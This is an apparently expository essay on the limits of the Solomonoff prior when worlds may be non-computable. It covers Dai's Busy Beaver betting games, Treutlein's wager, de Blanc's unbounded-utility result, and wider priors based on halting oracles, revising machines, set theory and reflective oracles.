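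A small fee would also limit the losses if the player could decline to bet. With a fee of two cents on each one-dollar bet, a guess is worth making only if its probability exceeds 51%, which happens in only finitely many rounds. The losses are unlimited because the player has to stake a whole dollar even when the difference in probability is almost zero.

Yudkowsky objected that the source in this game is an adversary more intelligent than the player. The same trick defeats every fixed procedure for guessing, and even "always 0" loses every bet if the source emits only 1s. He thought log loss was the right test of beliefs, and that a limit on forecasting errors should generally limit errors in decisions too, unless the environment is "devilish". A player facing a hostile source could also choose each guess by tossing a coin, and would win half the bets on average if the source couldn't foresee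 the tosses.

Dai replied that researchers had proved bounds on the number of wrong guesses as well as on probabilities, so counting wrong guesses is not a strange test. However, those bounds assume a computable source. Yudkowsky's objection also depends on hostile sources being rare, but the source in this game is non-computable, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't supply the probabilities for non-computable environments that we would need to say how rare such sources are. Still, asking for an example without an adversary is reasonable, and Dai then gave one.

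### Waiting for a Busy Beaver number

In Dai's second game, the source emits runs of 1s separated by single 0s. The lengths of the runs are the Busy Beaver numbers S(1), S(2), S(4), S(8) and so on, with the number of states doubling each time. The first three runs have 1, 6 and 107 digits, so the first three 0s appear in rounds 2, 9 and 117. The length of the next run, S(8), is unknown, but it is larger than S(6), which is larger than a power tower of eleven million tens.

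The players again choose 0 or 1 in each round. A bet on 0 pays $1 if the digit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) dollars whatever the digit is. So betting on 0 makes sense only if the probability of a 0 is above 2^(−100), or about one in 10^30.

A person who knows how the source works should bet on 1 in every round from round 118 onwards. This earns her more than S(8)/2^100 dollars, which is still an enormous amount, whereas betting on 0 until the next 0 appeared would earn her $1. Dai claimed that no computable strategy does better in the long run.

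The player who uses the Solomonoff prior makes a mistake after every 0. Short programs can make the next run twice as long as the last one, or make its length the square of the last one's, so the prior gives these patterns some probability. If such a program needs 60 extra bits, the probability of a 0 in the corresponding round is about 2^(−60). This is a trillion times the threshold, so the player bets on 0 and earns nothing. The real length of a later run takes far more than 100 bits to describe, even given all the earlier runs, so the player is betting on 1 when the 0 appears. Each mistaken bet costs only 2^(−100) dollars, but the player makes new ones after every 0, so the total shortfall grows without limit.

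These mistakes add very little to log loss. Giving probability 2^(−60) to a digit that doesn't appear adds about 10^(−18) bits. The prior has the same weakness in both games: the right bet depends on whether a probability is above some threshold, and the prior's forecasts are repeatedly just on the wrong side of it. The threshold is one half in the first game, where an adversary arranges the errors, and 2^(−100) in the second, where the source doesn't depend on what the player does.

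The shortfall is still a tiny share of the total winnings, because the runs quickly become so long that mistakes are extremely rare. Dai anticipated this complaint and suggested a slower source, on which each run's length is the smallest number that no program of up to 100 bits can compute from the earlier lengths. But there are fewer than 2^101 such programs, so no run can be longer than 2^101. Always betting on 1 would then earn at most about $2 per run, and possibly less, while always betting on 0 would earn $1. The simple rule's advantage is much clearer in the original game.

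### Betting with numbers nobody can write out

The person who knows the source can choose correctly without computing S(8). She only has to prove that S(8) is larger than 2^100, and a known six-state machine already runs for longer than that. Similarly, if Dai's believer thinks that the next digit is 0 with probability 1/S(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays S(101) dollars, her expected payoff is S(101)/S(100) dollars. This is more than $1 because an extra state always allows some machine to run for longer before it halts. The believer can therefore accept the bet at a price of $1, even though she can't write either number in digits.

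Dai concluded that a person whose reasoning is computable can make decisions with non-computable probabilities if she can prove that one option has a higher expected payoff than another. A player who must first turn every belief into a numeral can't do this directly. That player could make the same bets in the Busy Beaver game by giving 0 a probability of 2^(−200) in every round, and this forecast is in the Solomonoff mixture. But the mixture also contains forecasts of a 0 in particular rounds, and they have enough weight to cause the mistaken bets. The symbol S(8) gives the person a reason to disregard those forecasts.

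An earlier version of Dai's example, from 2008, asked how probable it is that another 0 will ever appear. Anyone who knows the source is certain that it will. With the Solomonoff prior, this probability falls very low towards the end of the later runs, because the shorter programs that would print another 0 have already done so too early and been eliminated, while the short program "only 1s from now on" has survived. Yudkowsky suspected that the beliefs of the person who knows the source were inconsistent, since she seemed sure that a 0 would come but also thought that no number of 1s would be enough. Those two beliefs would conflict, because if she is sure that a 0 will come, there must be some number of rounds within which she is at least 99% sure of seeing it. But she can specify that number as S(8) + 1, counted from the start of the run, even though she can't write it in digits.

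Symbolic reasoning doesn't settle every choice. Demski suggested treating such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, about which we can prove some facts but not others. Dai agreed that the person sometimes couldn't prove that either of two options was better. She would then need a theory of how to act on mathematical uncertainty, which Dai didn't have. He compared his proposal to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the rewrite would be an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that would also look for likely improvements that it couldn't prove.

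### Whether the person has an unfair advantage

In a later discussion, critics replied that the person wins because she knows the rule in advance, while the player who uses the Solomonoff prior starts from nothing. A rule designed for one source may also do worse on others that look similar. This objection is particularly strong because a tiny doubt about the rule is enough to change her bet. Suppose she has seen runs of 1, 6 and 107 digits and infers that they are Busy Beaver numbers. If she gives even a one in 10^29 chance to some other rule on which the next run has exactly 214 digits, she too should bet on 0 in the round after those 214 digits. Someone who had only watched the digits probably could not be certain enough to avoid the bets that follow from the prior.

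Dai answered that the usual argument for the prior already allows for opponents who know the rule from the start. On a computable source, the prior is supposed to do about as well in the long run as any computable player. The prior's defenders had extended this claim to non-computable sources, and he offered the game as a counterexample. If the claim is about winnings and not log loss, he is right, and it doesn't matter how the opponent came to know the rule. But the game doesn't show that someone could learn the rule by watching the source. Dai compared that problem to telling a halting oracle from an impostor.

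Yudkowsky eventually conceded that in a non-computable world, someone whose beliefs were statements in a logical language might make better decisions than someone who used the Solomonoff prior. This could happen if she could prove that one action had a higher expected value than another, and if her goals were also about a world described in that language. He did not accept that she could predict her observations better.

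His condition about goals matters because people care about things they will never observe, such as what happens to others after they die. A player who wants only to maximise the payouts she sees can judge every policy by its effect on her observations. But if she also cares about what she won't see, two hypotheses can give identical forecasts of all her observations and still differ in how much good her actions do. Giving one of them probability zero might then lead her to do much less good without making any of her forecasts worse.

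### A wager on worlds with more value

Treutlein (2018), in *A wager against Solomonoff induction*, argued that a future artificial general intelligence might overlook an immense amount of value if its prior gives non-computable universes probability zero. He modelled a universe as a set of "value locations", the places where something valuable can exist. On his account, a computable universe has only countably many of these, while a non-computable universe could have uncountably many.

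As a finite example, suppose that plan A produces 100 units of value if the world is computable and nothing if it isn't. Plan B produces 90 units in a computable world and a trillion in a non-computable one. If we give non-computable worlds a probability of one in a million, plan B has an expected value of about a million, and plan A about 100. If we give them zero probability, plan A has the higher expected value, but choosing it could be a serious mistake even if none of our forecasts are wrong.

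Treutlein also suggested that agents in countable and uncountable universes might gain from acausal trade. In such a trade, the parties never communicate, but each does something the other values because it expects the other, reasoning in a similar way, to do the same. An AI certain that one kind of universe did not exist would have no reason to trade with anyone in it.

However, the wager supports taking uncountable worlds seriously more directly than it supports taking non-computable ones seriously, because a world can be non-computable without having uncountably many value locations. A world with ten people and a halting oracle is non-computable, but is no more valuable for that reason than any other world with ten people. The computable structure whose observers split in two at every step contains uncountably many infinite histories, but whether it has uncountably many value locations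 depends on whether value belongs to whole histories or to single moments within them.

It also matters how much of a large world we can affect. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) describes a threat of paralysis, in which moral theories that add up value seem to imply that nothing we do makes a difference if the universe contains infinitely many happy and sad people and we can affect only finitely many. Treutlein's larger infinities don't avoid this problem. An uncountable set stays the same size when we add or remove countably many elements, so if only size counts, improving a million locations in an uncountable universe achieves nothing. The wager raises the stakes only for an agent that could affect uncountably many locations, and non-computable physics alone wouldn't let it do that.

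### When vast stakes take over

Suppose an agent could have such an effect, and that uncountable value always outweighs countable value. The agent should then give up any amount of countable value for a slightly better chance of uncountable value, even if that chance is one in 10^100. Also, for every infinite set there is a larger one, so by the same reasoning the agent should neglect the uncountable universe for a still larger and less probable one.

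Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that excluding non-computable worlds doesn't stop tiny probabilities of vast stakes from dominating every choice. He considered an agent that gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its data, with probabilities that don't shrink faster than some computable rate. The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. If that function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined.

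We can see why from the Busy Beaver numbers. Consider hypotheses on which an action saves one life for every step that some Turing machine takes before it halts. The record-holding five-state machine takes 47,176,870 steps, and its table fits in 44 bits. If we give this hypothesis a probability of 2^(−44), it adds about three millionths of a life to the expected total. A six-state machine needs 56 bits, but the six-state record is so large that it is still enormous after we divide it by 2^56.

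With more states, the number of lives keeps growing faster than any computable function, while the probability shrinks at a computable rate. The terms therefore get larger and larger, and their sum has no finite value. For every hypothesis in which the action saves that many lives, there is another of almost the same length in which it kills that many people, so we can't even say that the total is positive. More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many such hypotheses are consistent with any finite amount of data.

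Every hypothesis in this argument is computable, so an agent with the Solomonoff prior and unbounded utility already can't compare its options before non-computable worlds are added. But Treutlein's wager is no better supported in this setting, because comparing plans A and B requires their expected values to exist.

One way to restore them is to limit utility. If the worst possible outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, expected utilities always exist, and non-computable worlds with a total probability of one in a million can change the difference between two plans' expected utilities by at most one millionth. Giving those worlds probability zero can then lead to a worse choice only if the two plans are almost equally good in the computable worlds, and the expected loss is at most one millionth of the utility gap between the worst and best outcomes.

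## Priors built on oracles, revisable output and set theory

Giving non-computable worlds positive probability requires a wider prior than Solomonoff's. Such priors usually keep his rule that each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, but allow descriptions that ordinary programs cannot carry out. The main proposals use programs with a halting oracle, programs that can revise their output, or definitions in the language of set theory. Each covers worlds that the Solomonoff prior leaves out but still omits others.

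### How uncomputable the Solomonoff prior already is

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so to object that wider priors are uncomputable, we need to compare degrees of uncomputability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, did this with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of something a program can check. "Program *p* halts" needs one of these phrases: there is a step at which *p* has stopped. "Program *p* prints for ever" needs two: for every *n* there is a step by which *p* has printed *n* digits. A halting oracle answers all questions with one phrase. Questions with two need a stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle, and each further alternation needs a stronger oracle still.

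A machine with a halting oracle can compute every limit-computable function, meaning every function that an ordinary program can approach with estimates that eventually settle. The table shows how Leike and Hutter classified three versions of the prior.

| Version | Probability of a string | Forecast of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| The prior M | Approximable from below | Limit-computable |
| M rescaled so that probabilities add up | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
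| M without programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable on some universal machines | Not limit-computable on some universal machines |

Solomonoff proposed the rescaling because M loses probability to programs that stop printing. On the toy machine where one program prints 11 and then nothing more, M gives the next bit after 11 a probability of 33/42 of being 1 and 1/42 of being 0. Rescaling changes these to 33/34 and 1/34.

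Removing such programs from the start would require knowing which programs will never print again, which is a question of the harder kind. Leike and Hutter built a universal machine with a series of programs, each of which prints forever only if a chosen hard question has the answer yes. Anyone who could approximate the prior with such programs removed could work out the answers.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal is useless if a regular Turing machine cannot approximate it, so they require any ideal to be at least limit-computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets the same requirement for a "perfect agent". AIXI, the idealised agent based on the Solomonoff prior, fails this requirement by default, but an agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best can meet it. The requirement concerns which ideals are worth having, not which worlds exist, but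 it is still a fair test for wider priors. The Solomonoff prior's forecasts are already as uncomputable as the requirement allows.

### Programs with a halting oracle

The most direct extension feeds coin tosses to a universal machine that can consult a halting oracle. Short programs for this machine print the halting sequence, the digits of Ω or the list of Busy Beaver numbers, so each gets positive probability. So does the hypothesis that the aliens' box is always right about ordinary programs.

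The reasoner can now learn that the box is an oracle. As the record of correct answers grows, the total weight of explanations that use only ordinary programs falls towards zero, while the oracle hypothesis keeps all its weight. If the questions come in a fixed order, the ordinary explanations lose at most about 2 bits of weight each time the record doubles, so an oracle hypothesis that starts 20 bits behind needs at least about a thousand correct answers to catch up.

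But as Dai warned in 2005, this prior gives probability zero to a box that solves the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle. We could give half the weight to ordinary programs, a quarter to programs with a halting oracle, an eighth to programs with the next oracle, and so on. The combined prior covers every sequence that the language of arithmetic can define. But it excludes a box that correctly answers every yes-or-no question in arithmetic, because no program at any of these levels can answer them all.

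Even the prior with a single halting oracle fails Leike and Hutter's test. If its forecasts were limit-computable, a machine with a halting oracle could compute them and use Putnam's construction to print a sequence that the prior never learns. But the prior is supposed to learn every sequence that such machines print. Sterkenburg notes that diagonal arguments of this kind work at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

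### Machines that revise their output

Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, extends the prior without an oracle by letting a machine revise digits it has already printed. He calls an object describable if a finite program, which may run for ever, can print it while revising each digit only finitely many times. For example, one such program prints the halting sequence by writing a 0 for each program and changing it to a 1 if that program halts.

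Revising machines can settle on exactly the infinite sequences that a machine with a halting oracle can print. A revising machine can simulate the oracle by treating every program as if it runs for ever and redoing its work whenever one halts. Conversely, a machine with a halting oracle can check whether the revising machine will ever change a given digit again, and print the digit once it is final.

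Revision also makes some descriptions much shorter. An ordinary program needs about a trillion bits to output the first trillion digits of Ω, while a revising program needs only some fixed instructions and the number of digits, which takes about 40 bits to write.

Schmidhuber was looking for the probability distribution from which our universe's history comes. One of his examples is a universe with simple laws and some apparently random noise, in which the *n*th bit of noise is 1 if program *n* halts. No program can print this history without sometimes correcting its earlier output, but a short program that makes such corrections can describe it. He admits that the universe's inhabitants might have no effective way to detect the pattern.

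Some machines that can revise their output freely will change a digit back and forth for ever. Schmidhuber proved that no revising machine can, for every program, eventually settle on the right verdict about whether that program's output settles. The proof adapts the one for the halting problem. Suppose a machine U could always settle on the right verdict. We build a machine that takes the text of a program and uses U to test whether that program's output settles when it runs on its own text. While U's current verdict is "settles", our machine keeps flipping a digit, and while the verdict is "never settles", it leaves the digit alone. If we run our machine on its own text, U's final verdict is wrong either way.

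The prior that comes from feeding coin tosses to a freely revising machine is therefore very hard to approximate. No program can print estimates of it that always settle. In the 2009 exchange with Dai, Demski suggested approximating it partially by using a theorem prover to show that as many programs as possible settle. But he asked whether this would differ significantly from approximating the Solomonoff prior.

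Schmidhuber also considered a more limited machine, which may revise its output only in ways that never lower its value as a binary fraction, so the output always settles. The resulting prior dominates the Solomonoff prior and gives the halting sequence positive probability. Schmidhuber proved that a program can approximate this prior's string probabilities with estimates that settle. The quotient of two limit-computable functions is limit-computable if the divisor is never zero, so the prior's forecasts are limit-computable too. This prior therefore passes Leike and Hutter's test, just as the Solomonoff prior does, yet it allows for a box that is always right. The need to approximate an ideal is thus not a good reason to give halting oracles probability zero.

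However, this prior excludes the same box if the aliens swap the labels, so that 0 means "halts" and 1 means "never halts". If a program could settle on the swapped record by upward revisions, it would eventually confirm every "never halts". Together with a search for programs that halt, this would solve the halting problem. We could fix this by adding a copy of the machine that swaps all its digits, but other gaps would remain.

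Schmidhuber gives a proof by Marcus Hutter that no limit-computable distribution dominates all the others. Let P be such a distribution over the whole numbers, and suppose it gives every number a positive probability. We divide the numbers into blocks, with block *n* running from *n*² to (*n*+1)² − 1 and so containing 2*n* + 1 numbers. In each block, we find a number to which P gives the least probability. A new distribution Q gives that number *n* times as much probability as P does, and gives the rest of the block none. Since the block has more than 2*n* numbers, Q gives it less than half of what P gives it, so Q's total stays below 1. But the ratio of Q to P at the chosen numbers is *n*, which grows without limit, so P does not dominate Q.

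Q is also limit-computable. In each block, the program that approximates it keeps its current choice until the estimate for another number is clearly lower, which can happen only finitely many times.

The Solomonoff prior avoids this problem because it only has to dominate semimeasures that can be approximated from below, and it is itself one of them. Sterkenburg points out that the rescaled version is only limit-computable, and asks why we would not then be happy with a mixture of all limit-computable measures. That mixture would allow for halting oracles, but Hutter's proof suggests that it would not itself be limit-computable.

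### Definitions in set theory

Dai proposed skipping the levels of computation and measuring an object's complexity by its shortest description in a formal language for set theory. If the language has *n* symbols, a description of length *l* contributes *n*^(−*l*) to the object's weight. With 32 symbols, for example, each symbol takes 5 bits, and a description of 40 symbols contributes 2^(−200). As with programs for Ω, no description may be the beginning of another.

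This prior gives positive weight to nearly every structure in this report that has an exact definition, including the halting set and the oracles at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Set theory can also define which sentences of arithmetic are true, so the prior gives positive weight to a box that answers every question in arithmetic.

But Dai noticed that it gives zero weight to a device that decides whether any statement of set theory is true. This follows from Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose that a formula True(*s*) picked out exactly the true sentences of the language. Gödel's technique for making sentences refer to themselves would then give a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". L would be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. So no such formula exists, and the complete list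 of true sentences has no description in the language.

Each finite record of the device's answers still has a description, so again only the claim that the device is always right gets probability zero. Letting descriptions pick out probability measures as well as single objects would not help. Suppose a definable measure gave some sequence a probability of at least one in a thousand. At most a thousand sequences could have a probability that high, so we could define this one by its place in an alphabetical list of them.

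The table shows which boxes each prior allows for, meaning that it gives positive probability to the box always being right.

| Prior | Box for halting | Box for halting with a halting oracle | Box for all of arithmetic | Box for all of set theory | Limit-computable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Upward revisions only | Only if 1 means "halts" | No | No | No | Yes |
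| Programs with a halting oracle | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Definitions in set theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Descriptions that nobody can evaluate

Another difficulty with the set-theoretic prior is that we may be unable to tell which object a description picks out. Dai (2012), in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, discussed a commenter's example, "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute it, so it is unclear whether the description should add to the weight of 0 or of 1.

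Dai answered that it adds to the weight of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the weight of 1 otherwise, even though we don't know which. He compared this to our inability to compute the Solomonoff prior, and hoped that a general theory of mathematical uncertainty would deal with both. People already have to act under such uncertainty, for example when they decide whether to look for a fast algorithm for NP problems, although the usual axioms might not settle whether one exists.

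The comparison is fair if the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value, but that is more controversial than the claim that every program either halts or does not. If the hypothesis has no truth value, the description doesn't specify a definite object, and the set-theoretic prior is not fully defined. This one description would hardly change any forecast, since if it were 200 bits long, its weight would be only 2^(−200). But the axioms leave infinitely many statements unsettled, and some of the descriptions that depend on them may be short.

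### A dispute about second-order logic

Dai also restated the Tarski problem for a prior based on second-order logic, whose statements can be about all sets of objects as well as the objects themselves. If aliens say they have a device that decides every statement in this logic, the prior gives their claim probability zero, but Dai thinks we would give it a small positive probability.

Yudkowsky first replied that zero was correct, because a device that answers every question about the universe would have to answer questions about itself. If we asked whether it would answer "no" to this very question, neither "yes" nor "no" would be right. But Dai's device answers questions about a logic, not about the universe that contains the device. A stronger language can describe both the device and the universe without contradiction.

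Yudkowsky then suggested that second-order logic could describe a similar device after all, one that prints "true" for a sentence if the sentence holds in every set. Dai objected with the sentence "the axioms of set theory are false". He held that these axioms describe the universe of all sets, and that no single set is big enough to satisfy them. The sentence would then hold in every set, so Yudkowsky's device would print "true", while Dai's would print "false". Yudkowsky replied that some sets can satisfy the usual axioms, so the output depends on which collection of sets the device is about. He doubted that there is a largest such collection.

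Dai wanted a method of induction that, for any formal language, gives positive probability to a device that decides which of its sentences are true, or else a good reason for giving the device zero. Yudkowsky replied that none of the languages covered by "any" can define truth for all of them. Both seem to be right. We can give Dai's device positive probability by moving to a stronger language, so the zero comes from our choice of language, not from the device being impossible. But the stronger language cannot define truth for its own sentences, and a device that decides their truth will get zero instead. Dai agreed that Tarski's result is a problem beyond attempts to extend Solomonoff's prior.

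### Berry's paradox for priors

In 2009 Dai presented another argument, which does not depend on any particular language. It adapts Berry's paradox, the puzzle about the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables.

Let P be any probability distribution over the whole numbers. The argument needs an extremely small threshold with a short definition. Dai used 1/T, where T is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one below. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most T numbers can have a probability of 1/T or more. Let *x* be the smallest number whose probability is below 1/T.

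We have just described *x* briefly, as "the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/T". A universal prior should give a reasonable probability to anything with a short description. If P takes 1,000 bits to define and the rest of the description takes 100, we might expect *x* to have a probability of about 2^(−1,100), which is far more than 1/T. But P gives *x* less than 1/T, so P is not universal. The same is true of every other distribution we could define, with a different *x* for each.

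Some commenters on Dai's 2012 post pointed out that the description of *x* includes the description of P, which might be very long. But the description of P would have to be longer than anyone could write down before 1/T became a reasonable probability for *x*.

A better objection is that the description may not let us compute *x*. If P is the Solomonoff prior, no short program prints *x*, so *x* is complex by that prior's standard and its low probability is justified. Dai asked in reply how we could be so sure that no uncomputable physics would allow a device that finds *x* and shows it to us.

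That reply is more convincing with a less extreme threshold, because no one could display a number as large as the one Dai describes. With a threshold of 2^(−10,000), *x* has about 10,000 binary digits, which fit on a few pages. A device that could evaluate the Solomonoff prior could print *x*. If the hypothesis that someone has such a device takes 500 bits to state, a prior based on definitions would give that hypothesis a probability of about 2^(−500), whereas the Solomonoff prior gives *x* a probability of less than 2^(−10,000).

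### A version without description lengths

Demski doubted that a short description must make an object probable, and asked whether the argument could rely on dominance alone. Dai then showed how to construct, from any distribution P, a distribution P′ that P does not dominate.

Let T(1) be 3, and let each later T(*n*) be a tower of 3s of height T(*n* − 1). Let *x*ₙ be the first object whose probability under P is below 1/T(*n*). P′ gives *x*ₙ a probability of 1/3ⁿ and gives every other object a fixed multiple of its probability under P, chosen so that the total is 1. If the same object is *x*ₙ for several values of *n*, we can use the smallest *n*.

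| *n* | P gives *x*ₙ less than | P′ gives *x*ₙ at least | P′ exceeds P by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/7,625,597,484,987 | 1/9 | 847,288,609,443 |
| 3 | 1/(a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 3s) | 1/27 | that tower divided by 27 |

The factor grows without limit, so P does not dominate P′. This version assumes nothing about simplicity. It resembles Hutter's proof about limit-computable distributions but works for any distribution we can define.

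We could mix P and P′ to get a prior that dominates both, but applying the same construction to the mixture would produce a distribution that the mixture does not dominate. So no definable prior can dominate every definable prior. This is consistent with the Solomonoff prior's guarantee, which covers only distributions that can be approximated from below, because when P is the Solomonoff prior, P′ cannot be approximated that way.

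### Whether the object is well defined

Demski also suspected that *x* was ill-defined. He thought its description might refer to every level of Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language defines truth for the one below. We might then have to treat the description as neither true nor false, as some theories treat the sentence "this sentence is false".

Dai answered that if P is well defined, so is *x*. A language at most one level above the one that defines P can describe *x*. A problem arises only if we try to talk about all well-defined distributions at once, and we can refute any proposed universal prior without doing so. This seems right, and Demski agreed that on his approach the prior itself would fail to be well defined. He expected any real solution to the older paradoxes to apply to this one too, but he did not think current solutions were satisfactory, because they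 avoid contradiction by limiting what a language can refer to, and he wanted a language without such limits.

Demski later described a more modest goal. He hoped for a prior with extra properties, such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle if there is enough evidence for it. He did not expect it to beat Solomonoff's prior outright at prediction, because any prior we use will need a computable approximation. The Berry argument doesn't count against this goal, because a prior can recognise halting oracles without being universal.

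### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015, also make it possible for a prior to be one of its own hypotheses, without the lost probability of semimeasures. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that toss coins and can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine prints 1 with probability greater than a given number *p*. The oracle answers yes if it does, and no if the machine prints 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. In all other cases it may answer at random.

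This freedom avoids the usual contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that borderline case the oracle may answer at random.

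A reflective oracle lets us turn every such machine into a predictor whose probabilities add up to 1. A machine with the same oracle can compute the weighted mixture of all these predictors, so the mixture is one of its own hypotheses. Putnam's construction no longer defeats the mixture, because when a machine is built to print the less probable digit, the forecasts end up close to one half and the digits behave like coin tosses, which the mixture predicts as well as anything can. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so this kind of prior can also pass Leike and Hutter's test.

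A prior built on a reflective oracle doesn't necessarily allow for halting oracles. We could try to test whether a program halts by building a machine that runs the program and prints 1 if it stops, then asking the reflective oracle whether the machine prints 1 with probability greater than one half. If the program halts, the oracle must answer yes. If it never halts, the machine prints nothing, so no rule fixes the oracle's answer, and a yes doesn't show that the program halts. Some reflective oracles can't be used to solve the halting problem by any method, and a prior built on one of these gives probability zero to a box that always solves it.

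A stronger reflective oracle can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. However, the proof that no program H exists also applies to machines with this oracle, so none of them can always determine whether another will stop. A class of hypotheses can therefore contain its own mixture and still leave out stronger devices.

### Whether the problem is still open

Dai's 2012 post also asked whether the Solomonoff prior might be good enough in practice, so that an AI approximating it would do as well as any other agent we could build, even if some of its beliefs were wrong. His November 2025 post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* links back to that list, which suggests he has not dropped these questions. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, cites the story of the halting oracle and asks whether the restriction to computable worlds is arbitrary. He thinks this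 problem and two others affect every formal prior he can think of. He concludes that we should not define probabilities by a formal prior, and that for philosophically confusing questions we should ask which action or bet is at stake.

One commenter on Dai's 2012 post suggested, more simply, that if someone built a device that exceeded Turing machines, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever the device could output. Scientists might well do something like this, but they would need something other than Bayes' rule to decide when. A reasoner who mixes in a wider prior from the start doesn't need a separate rule, because evidence from the device will shift weight to the hypotheses that allow for such a device.

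The mixture adds very little to forecasting loss. Suppose we give 99% of the weight to the Solomonoff prior and 1% to a prior built on programs with a halting oracle. By the log-loss bound for mixtures, the total log loss is at most about 0.015 bits above the Solomonoff prior's and about 6.6 bits above the oracle prior's, however long the sequence is. Tarski's theorem and the Berry argument imply that we could always widen the mixture further, but this is no reason to stop at ordinary programs.
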